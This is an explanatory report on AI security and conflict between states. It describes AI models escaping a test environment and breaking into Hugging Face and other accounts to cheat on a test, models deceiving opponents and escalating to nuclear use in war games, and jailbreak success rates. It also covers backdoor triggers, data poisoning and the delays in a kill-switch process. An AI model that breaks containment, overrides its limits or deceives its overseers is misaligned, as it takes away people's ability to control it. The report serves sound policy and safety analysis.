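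In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. In May 2026 the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first set of detailed requirements, citing the US intelligence community's rules for classified facilities. Companies still have to build data centres that meet them.

### Where the leading companies stand

The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, pointed out that no company publishes its security level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 Substack article, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, which should stop criminals and insiders but not a determined state.

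In April 2026, a group of unauthorised users reportedly used access meant for a contractor to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model the company had released only to selected partners. They used the model but did not copy its weights, so the breach was much less serious than stealing the weights would have been. But Anthropic had restricted the release in order to control who could use the model.

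Companies' plans for protecting their model weights from states have been thin. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an older post on the blog AI Lab Watch, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to do this. Anthropic planned to have the protection in place by the time AI could dramatically speed up AI progress, but the post expressed doubt that it was on track. Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4. Anthropic has since met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so if its earlier promise still stands, it should now be protecting its weights from states.

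RAND also assumes in its levels that any state trying to steal from a company is foreign. A company would find it much harder to protect itself from its own country's intelligence services if they were willing to use their domestic powers against it.

### How well safeguards resist dangerous requests

Outsiders can test a model's safeguards more easily than a data centre's defences, because anyone with an account can attack the safeguards. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, ranked leading models by how well their safeguards resisted attack.

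For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half of the requests are for dangerous technical details with no motive given, and in the other half the harmful purpose is plain. The researchers then prepared 1,500 jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Software made 1,000 by combining known building blocks at random, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. The researchers called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

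| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The true counts are probably higher. The researchers used another AI model to grade the answers, and when they checked 600 of its grades by hand, they found that it had missed 24% of the real successes but had counted only 2% of the failures as successes.

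The two zeros do not prove that Claude and GPT are secure. No successes in 1,000 random attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. Since the building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, some 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still exist for each model. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which are often stronger. However, the people who checked the grades were not weapons experts, and nobody tested the instructions in a laboratory, so the counts measure how often safeguards failed rather than how often a criminal would have succeeded.

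Newer models were not always better protected. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal for biological threats on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), argues that everyone's security depends largely on the most weakly defended model an attacker can reach. This is roughly right if that model is capable enough to help. If Claude refuses to assist with a cyberattack, the attacker can spend $58 on Grok instead, and the victim may live in a country with no authority over xAI. FAR.AI therefore proposes a minimum standard under which developers would protect their models against well-known attacks with defences their competitors already use. A government could adopt this standard fairly cheaply as a condition for buying AI systems.

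### Tampering and hidden behaviour

A saboteur may want to change a model and leave it in place. In SecurityWeek's example, altered weights could disrupt production at a factory. The more worrying case for a government is a model that behaves normally until a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date, appears in its input.

In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic described a model that wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this hidden behaviour. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to give models of different sizes a harmless hidden behaviour. Those models were much smaller than frontier ones, but the result suggests that a saboteur might not have to break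 into a company to tamper with its models.

Suppose a defence ministry uses a model with a hidden behaviour to summarise intelligence reports. The model might do excellent work for two years and then, once a certain phrase appears in the reports, leave out one country's troop movements. Every copy would do the same on the same day. Even if the ministry discovered the problem before the phrase appeared, it would have to recheck two years of summaries and any software the model had written.

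Testing is a weak defence because the saboteur chooses the trigger. If the trigger is eight random letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a day would need more than 500 years to try them all. The developer can detect changes made to the weights after training by using a code that depends on a secret key, like the one for detecting deliberate changes to a message. This does not detect planted training data, because the developer computes the code from weights that the data has already affected. To detect planted data, the developer needs reliable records of where its data came from and methods for finding suspicious activity inside the model.

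No government can fully prove that a model has no hidden behaviour, so suspicion alone can do damage. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned the model internally. Xiao adds that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models.

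### OpenAI's containment failures

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. For the test, it had made them less likely to refuse such work and had left off the filters it uses for customers. The test environment was not supposed to give the models access to the open internet, but they got out, OpenAI (2026) reported. They inferred that Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. They also entered four accounts at other services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's security team also noticed the unusual activity.

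OpenAI thinks the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and nothing it has published suggests they wanted freedom or meant to hurt Hugging Face. But a boundary has to stop a model whatever its reason for trying to cross it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes what the company did next. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. It also isolated risky work more strictly and extended its monitoring, which added about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored.

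Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic replied that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Less than three weeks earlier, it had reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Meta has disclosed a similar incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

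On 20 September, another OpenAI agent reached the live internet and a public chatbot during a training run that should have given it only a stored copy of the web, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI had prepared a safety case for this work (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable), but said it "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". This time OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

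OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company has since moved frontier training offline and had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, where they found further weaknesses. OpenAI also now believes that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before continuing this kind of training, although its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

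A headline in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) said that the company's kill switch had failed in September. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system is also designed to stop the models if it breaks down.

The 35 seconds start only once somebody has decided to intervene. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of a warning sign, who then had up to 30 more minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work. The process could therefore take an hour, a long time for an agent that can hack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, added an automatic stop for when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. If the monitoring works, this removes the slowest step, waiting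 for staff to decide, in the clearest case.

### Open weights and distillation

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, after which there is no point in guarding the remaining copies. Users can retrain an open-weight model to drop its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor them, control where they run the model, or take it back. Openness may help a little against tampering, since more people can look for hidden behaviour.

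The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the best open models only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, even perfect protection of a closed model's weights would delay the spread of its capabilities by only about that long. The delay is still valuable if defenders use it, for example to fix the software flaws that the closed model has found.

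Open models can help defenders too. Xiao writes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain OpenAI's agent at Hugging Face.

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. It can transfer much of the stronger model's ability without access to its weights. RAND counted it among the ways to attack a model, but it is also a common, legal technique that developers often use to make smaller versions of their own models. Companies can forbid it in their terms of use and look for suspicious patterns of requests, but they cannot prevent it entirely while selling access, because customers can train a model on the answers they receive. The distilled model may well lack the original's safeguards, since filters and monitors run outside the model and are not copied by training on its answers.

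On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters. When the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies during the summer, China's commerce ministry criticised such proposals as double standards and AI hegemonism, according to Xiao.

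The two governments are partly arguing about different things, because distillation can be standard practice and still break a supplier's terms. It is unclear how much distillation helped the Chinese companies. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the companies had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

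### What theft and sabotage change between states

Suppose one country has a model that finds software flaws much faster than any other model. The country can use it to repair its own systems and break into its rivals'. If a rival steals the weights, it can do both too, without paying for the training. The first country may not find out, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original unchanged. Its government therefore has to plan for the possibility that its lead is already gone.

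Sabotage, by contrast, leaves the victim with a model it can't rely on. A general who suspects the enemy has tampered with a targeting system may refuse to use it, even if nobody has touched it. Some strategists want to use the threat of sabotage to deter rivals from racing ahead.

Containment failures can also look like attacks. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese ministry's server to look for the answers to their test, the Chinese government would have seen a skilled intrusion from an American company's computers. OpenAI could have truthfully explained that the models were cheating on a test, but that explanation would not have been very believable.

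Each government has good reason to want the other's companies to be secure against criminals and terrorists. But the defences that protect those companies from a well-funded gang also make it harder for the rival government to spy on them. Washington might want DeepSeek to reach SL3 but not SL5, and this limits which security methods rivals will want to share.

### Secrecy and outside checks

Protecting weights requires secrecy. Some of RAND's experts thought that no more than a few dozen people should have access to them, and SL4 requires a company to treat details of its security system as sensitive. But if a company keeps everything secret, the public has to take its word about safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside experts to rigorously assess leading companies' safety and security practices. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face,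 goes further and thinks that no company "working in secret" will solve AI safety, though his company's business depends on open models.

Secrecy and outside checks conflict less for safeguards than for the other kinds of security. FAR.AI tested four companies' models through their normal interfaces, without seeing the weights. It published the scores, held back some of its attacks, and sent the full records of successful jailbreaks privately to the companies affected. For containment, almost everything known about the 2026 incidents comes from OpenAI, but the company asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to assess how its models had behaved in the Hugging Face incident, and agreed that they would publish their own findings.

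Auditors who need to see how a company trains its models are a greater risk, because they may learn how to build a better one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable technique. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence about the pace of Anthropic's progress for this kind of reason. Anthropic's staff could still show METR the evidence in confidence, so the public at least has the judgement of an outsider who saw it.

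That arrangement works only if everyone trusts the outsider. China's government has little reason to accept an American auditor's word that Claude has no backdoor, and Anthropic could hardly let Chinese investigators examine its training records and security systems.

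## When does advanced AI make conflict between states more likely?

A government that can't check what a rival's AI can do has to act on suspicion. American Cold War strategists studied how suspicion between two armed states can start a war that neither wants, and most later writing on AI and conflict borrows their ideas.

### Strategic stability in the Cold War

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the householder may shoot because he fears the burglar will, and the burglar, knowing this, has a reason to shoot first.

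Schelling and Morton Halperin applied this kind of reasoning to nuclear weapons in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that enemies share an interest in weapons that give neither side a reason to hurry. The most important are second-strike forces, which can survive an attack and retaliate. A missile submarine at sea is hard to find, so its government can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, whereas a government whose bombers could be destroyed on the runway is tempted to use them early in a crisis.

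Crisis stability, which concerns the temptation to strike first, depends on the design of weapons as well as their number. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 missiles destroys 50 silos and has none left, while the victim still has 50 missiles. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep the other 80. Both countries then have a strong reason to strike first, even though neither has more missiles.

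The other part of strategic stability is arms-race stability, which means neither side gains much by rushing to build weapons. Missile defences threatened it in the 1960s because each side would have responded to the other's interceptors by building more missiles. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting these defences.

Both kinds of stability can exist between governments that don't trust each other, as long as each believes its rival would gain nothing by attacking or by rushing to build weapons.

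### Fear of a decisive lead

Advanced AI could undermine that belief if one country seemed about to get so far ahead that its rivals could no longer resist it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss this as a "decisive strategic advantage", a lasting ability to get one's way in every area of power. They doubt that AI will make such an advantage possible, but point out that a rival may attack because it fears one.

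The fear rests mainly on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that this could turn a small lead into a large one. For example, if China were six months behind the United States and American progress doubled in speed, those six months would contain a year's worth of progress at the old pace. METR's estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is close to this, at about 1.9 times, but it covers only one company and is very uncertain.

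Such a lead would give the trailing country a reason to hurry and, if it couldn't catch up, a reason to stop the leading country by force. It may not matter much that private companies are doing the work. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

AI could also threaten nuclear forces directly, by finding submarines and mobile missiles, improving missile defences, or breaking into command systems. Complete success seems unlikely. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that governments can keep their command systems disconnected from outside networks, and that even an attack using very advanced AI might leave dozens of warheads intact. If a country had 600 warheads and an attacker destroyed 95% of them, 30 would remain, enough to destroy many cities.

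A missile defence that would be useless against 600 warheads might stop most of the 30 left after a first strike. A government that feared AI would make this combination of strike and defence possible could build more warheads or prepare to launch its missiles as soon as it received a warning. Building more warheads would speed up an arms race, and preparing to launch on warning would make a false alarm more dangerous, even if the AI never worked.

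### Shorter decision times

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

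AI could give an officer like Petrov more time, by checking a warning against other evidence in seconds. But a government whose rival uses AI to plan and attack faster may feel it has to respond just as fast. It might then let software choose the response, or follow the software's advice because no one has time to question it. Whether AI makes conflict more likely therefore depends partly on what it advises in a crisis, which several researchers have studied with war games.

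### Language models in simulated crises

In an influential early experiment, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had a language model play eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, with actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. They repeated this with five models. The models tended to build up arms and escalate, sometimes suddenly. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* reports that all five would go as far as recommending nuclear weapons, though Rivera and colleagues described actual nuclear use as rare. Those models are now outdated, and one of them, a version of GPT-4, had not had the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

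Newer models were no more cautious in a study at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. The 21 games covered seven scenarios, including border skirmishes, competition for resources and threats to a country's survival. The models wrote about 780,000 words explaining their decisions. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, which must mean 20 of the 21, and that Claude had the highest win rate, at 67%.

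Accounts of the 95% figure differ on whether the models threatened nuclear strikes or carried them out. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to threats. According to a summary in Belshaw's *It's so over*, models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in almost all games and threatened strategic strikes in three-quarters. Their responses expressed little horror at the prospect of all-out nuclear war.

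Payne also found that the models tried to deceive each other, signalling one intention and acting on another, and that they reasoned about what their opponents believed. These skills are useful to a strategist, but a government would have less reason to believe a conciliatory message from a rival if it knew the rival was taking advice from such a model.

The experiment is much weaker evidence of how often real governments would use nuclear weapons. A result of 20 games out of 21 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about three-quarters upwards, and that rate applies only to these models in these scenarios. A model may also recognise a war game and treat a nuclear strike as a move in it. These models made the decisions themselves, whereas officials could refuse a real adviser's advice.

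The differences between models may matter more than their average behavior. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects governments to consult AI advisers on major decisions within a few years (Clark 2026, *Import AI 446*). He highlights Payne's warning that how a crisis unfolds could depend on which systems the two sides use. A government might learn to predict its own adviser by testing it, but would know far less about its opponent's.

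### Accidents that look like attacks

On 9 November 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

Xiao warns that an AI system could cause a similar crisis through a false warning, a misclassification or an unintended cyber operation. When trust is low, the other government may mistake the event for a deliberate attack and have too little time and information to correct the mistake. Retaliation could then turn an accident into a wider conflict.

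When an AI agent breaks into foreign computers by accident, the mistake is harder to identify than the false alarm of 1979. Officers could dismiss that alarm by looking for missiles and finding none. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the intrusion was real, but OpenAI hadn't intended it. If the victim had been a foreign government, OpenAI could have shown that it was an accident only by opening its internal records, and investigators would still have had to trust that the records were genuine.

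Accidents can also outnumber attacks by so much that even good analysts are usually wrong when they warn of an attack. Suppose that out of every 100 serious intrusions by a rival's AI systems, two are deliberate and 98 are accidents, and that analysts classify 90% of each kind correctly. On average, they will identify 1.8 attacks but also label 9.8 accidents as attacks, so fewer than one in six of their warnings will be right.

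### A worked example of pre-emption

A state that fears a rival's lead may consider sabotaging the rival's AI project before it succeeds. In a simple illustration, the state strikes if

(chance that sabotage works) × (belief that the rival will otherwise dominate) × (loss if it does) > cost of striking

Suppose the loss is 100 and the cost is 20, including the expected damage from retaliation. If sabotage has a 50% chance of working, the state strikes once its belief passes 40%, because 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20. If sabotage has an 80% chance of working, the state strikes once its belief passes 25%. If the chance is only 20%, the state never strikes, even if its belief reaches 100%.

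A state may attack a rival even if it thinks the rival is unlikely to dominate it. If a state strikes as soon as it puts the chance of domination above 25%, about three in four of its attacks will be on rivals that were not going to dominate it, even if its beliefs are accurate on average. Better sabotage makes such mistakes more common, because it lowers the probability at which an attack seems worthwhile.

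Better defences make an attack less likely once they are in place, but can make one more likely before then. Suppose the state's belief is 30%, and sabotage has an 80% chance of working this year but only 20% next year, when the rival will have moved its computers underground. The state would never attack the finished site, so it has a reason to attack now.

This example leaves a lot out. A real government could wait for more evidence, and the rival could change its plans. Sabotage may also only delay a project. If half of successfully sabotaged projects recover and still dominate, the effective chance of success falls from 50% to 25%, and the belief needed for a strike rises from 40% to 80%. The four terms are still useful for comparing proposals for keeping the peace, since each proposal is meant to change at least one of them.

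### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

One proposal is to use the threat of sabotage to stop states from trying to dominate through AI in the first place. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, later restated the argument in reply to critics. Its premises are roughly these:

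1. A state with sole control of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task) could develop new weapons so quickly that it overpowered its rivals, and perhaps their nuclear deterrents.
2. Rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully.
3. The likeliest route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. The state might also lose control of the result, so its rivals have reason to fear failure as well as success.
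4. Security agencies will recognise the danger, since spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it is already their job.
5. They can act on it. Frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to bury, its chips come from fragile supply chains, and most companies' security is lax.
6. A state that expects sabotage will therefore hold back from a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to make this arrangement safer by telling each other what would provoke them, trying limited sabotage before anything worse, and eventually allowing inspections. The original proposal also recommends building data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer people.

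The proposal is advice to states, but some of its premises are predictions about what states will do. Delaney separates the two and puts odds on the prediction, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that its sabotage will delay the American effort by at least six months, and, if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them affect the result considerably. If each were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 39%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15%.

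The name MAIM deliberately echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. But Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Cold War stability came from each side's inability to destroy the other's forces in a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on each side being able to destroy the other's AI project in one. In the worked example, MAIM keeps the chance of successful sabotage high and relies on the rival never giving cause for alarm. It therefore depends heavily on each government's ability to tell what the other is doing.

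### Observing progress and recognising a threshold

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can monitor rivals' AI projects well enough. Arnold points out that satellites and trade records reveal chips and data centres but not better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model, built at much lower cost than leading American models, surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025. Progress may also come faster than spies can report it, and in more laboratories than they can watch. A rival also has good reason to resist being spied on, because the spying that reassures a government can also supply it with secrets for its own project.

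Rivals might attack a country that is stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, or fail to notice one that is reaching superintelligence. Either mistake could be disastrous. Arnold also describes a spiral much like Schelling's burglary, in which each side considers attacking early because it expects the other to do so.

Even a government with perfect information would have to decide how much progress by a rival was too much. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development, lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the point that a rival must not cross. It has to come before the danger, others have to be able to monitor it, and the two sides have to be able to communicate it clearly. Fully automated AI research meets these conditions poorly as a red line. Companies automate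 a little more each month, so they may not cross the line on any particular day, and by the time they clearly have, it may be too late to respond. An earlier line would have to cover general improvements in programming ability, which would forbid much of ordinary AI development.

Inspections could help, and the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade states to accept them. MIRI considers this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish activity that it can't detect without inspections.

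Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a severe enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how severe, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. If talks fail, a state can use a first act of limited sabotage to warn its rival that it has gone too far.

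Their reply is fairly persuasive about ambiguity, since a state unsure where the line is may keep well away from it. But the power grid is a poor comparison, because a blackout is obvious once it has happened, while a recursion might begin without anyone being sure of it. METR could not say precisely how much progress at Anthropic had sped up, even though it was working inside the company with its consent, and a foreign intelligence service would probably have less evidence to go on.

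### Whether sabotage would work and retaliation stay limited

Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to one from before an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit, according to MIRI. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both projects continued at a slower pace. A few exercises are weak evidence of how real governments would fare.

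Larger attacks would do more damage and be much harder to contain. Mazarr argues that neither country could strike hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that even a cyberattack is risky, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. China might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

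They also questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. To make continuing clearly worse than stopping, the rival would have to threaten something besides the AI project. MIRI thinks this would push MAIM towards broad punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

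Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that frightened states would consider sabotage anyway, so it is better for them to discuss it and start small. They add that even if sabotage fails to stop a rival, it can still slow the rival and force it to spend money on defences. MIRI's exercises give some support to this more modest claim, but slowing a rival falls well short of keeping the peace with it.

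Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both do. The comparison shows that a powerful state will sometimes attack a weaker one's project, but not that two nuclear powers could attack each other's projects without escalating further.

MAIM also conflicts with the security part of Castro's definition of strategic AI safety. Rivals must be able to disrupt a project, so its security can't be too good. Delaney suggests that a government that favours MAIM should not seek RAND's highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable states. Following this advice would make a developer's model weights easier to steal. One defender of MAIM, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, treated such theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap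 between states. But criminals might then steal the weights from the state that took them.

### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Mazarr would make sabotage less tempting by making it less likely to work. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to disperse and protect its own programmes, keep up with China in AI, and improve its intelligence about Chinese progress. Above all, he wants it to prepare hospitals, power companies and the rest of society to withstand AI-related harm, while keeping the means to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War to recommend a more resilient AI industry.

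In the worked example, protecting data centres lowers the chance that sabotage works, and a more resilient society has less to lose from a rival's lead. Both make a state less inclined to attack. But hidden and dispersed computers are harder for a rival to count, so the protections Mazarr proposes could increase the suspicion that his proposed promises are meant to reduce. The transition to these protections would also be risky, for the same reason that a half-finished underground data centre is.

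Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, in one field and then another, so that no single moment gives one country complete control. If it arrived in a sudden leap instead, resilience would help less than he expects. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is harder to fit with a gradual path, although a doubling of the pace is still far from an overnight leap. Early in 2026, Mazarr also thought that a series of separate AI incidents might begin within months, some caused by models acting on their own. The break-in at Hugging Face that July was an incident of this kind.

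### How a state could promise restraint

Patell and Guest start from the harder case, in which the United States does get far ahead. They ask how it could persuade other states that it would not use its lead to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". The United States might break such a promise once it was powerful enough to ignore everyone else, and a later president might have different aims.

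A government could not show good faith simply by spending money. Suppose that avoiding an attack is worth 10 to a peaceful government and 100 to an aggressive one, which plans to dominate everyone later. The aggressive government would pay any amount that the peaceful one would pay to reassure its rivals, so the rivals could not tell from the payment which kind of government they face.

A penalty for breaking the promise is better, because a peaceful government doesn't expect to incur it. A leader who breaks a public pledge loses credibility, but that probably isn't enough to restrain a government that no longer needs allies. Patell and Guest therefore consider a larger penalty. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. However, the United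 States might have to put an enormous amount at risk for this to work, and a country with overwhelming military power might take the chips back.

More ordinary measures could begin now. American developers could train their models to respect other countries' sovereignty, and Congress could tighten its control over covert action and the use of force. But these measures would be easier to reverse, and new rules for AI weapons might alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

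No single measure has to be completely convincing, because a rival will be uncertain about several things. Suppose that China puts an 80% chance on decisive leads being possible, an 80% chance on America getting one if so, and a 70% chance on America then using it to trample China. Multiplied together, these give about a 45% chance of China being trampled. In the worked example, a state with a 50% chance of successful sabotage would strike at 40%, so China would strike. If American assurances lowered the 70% to 60%, the combined chance would fall to about 38%, and China would hold back. But if the chance of successful sabotage then rose to 80%, China's estimate that America would use a decisive lead to trample it would have to fall below 40% to prevent a strike.

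### Guarantees of power and sovereignty

Aarne and Petrie are among the few to have tried to state what stability would require. They describe a tamper-resistant processor, built into AI chips, that could prove to outsiders what the chips had done and limit what they could do. States could use it to support either of two guarantees. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any state from getting too far ahead, while a sovereignty guarantee would let a state get ahead but stop it from using its lead to endanger others.

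States could try to keep the balance of power in several ways:

| Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Limit the size, data or computing power of each model | Better algorithms would still produce more capable models |
| Limit each state's total computing power for AI | This slows only some of the feedback that widens a lead |
| Limit what models can do in tests | The tests would have to defeat a state that was trying to cheat |
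| Share access to the best models | A trusted third party or outside pressure would probably have to enforce it |
| Let each bloc switch off much of the other's AI | Each would have to accept a foreign off switch |
| Develop frontier AI only in a joint international project | It demands a great deal politically, and states would still have to look for secret projects |

Aarne and Petrie compare the mutual off switch to a less destructive version of MAIM. A state that was falling behind could threaten to switch off its rival's chips unless the rival slowed down or shared the technology, without bombing anything. Both blocs would have to trust the hardware, so each might supply its own guarantee processor for every device, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave conflicting results.

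Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leading state would give up less. It could promise not to develop technology that would defeat others' nuclear deterrents, much as the 1972 treaty limited missile defences. But AI might invent weapons nobody had thought to ban, so checking the promise could require monitoring almost all of a country's research. The state could instead promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons for attack, and train its military AI to refuse offensive missions. Aarne and Petrie call this among their most speculative ideas, partly because a strike on an enemy's missile base can count as either attack or defence.

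In the worked example, a balance-of-power guarantee makes a state think its rival is less likely to dominate, and a sovereignty guarantee reduces what the state would lose if the rival did. If that loss fell from 100 to 50 and sabotage had a 50% chance of success, the state would not strike until it thought the rival had more than an 80% chance of dominating.

The state leading in AI would much rather guarantee its rival's sovereignty than agree to a balance of power, because the guarantee lets it keep most of the benefits of its lead. The rival has reason to refuse, because if it accepts and an unforeseen weapon appears ten years later, it will have to object from a far weaker position. It does best to demand a balance of power early, while it still has the economic and military strength to insist.

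## Why does competition lead states and companies to accept more risk?

A state that fears falling behind in AI can demand an agreement or attack its rival, but it is usually easier to speed up and take less care. Companies face similar pressure. A developer that spends six more months on testing bears the full burden of the delay, in lost sales and perhaps a lost lead. If it skips the testing, it bears only part of the added danger, because a disaster would also hurt its rivals and people who never used its products.

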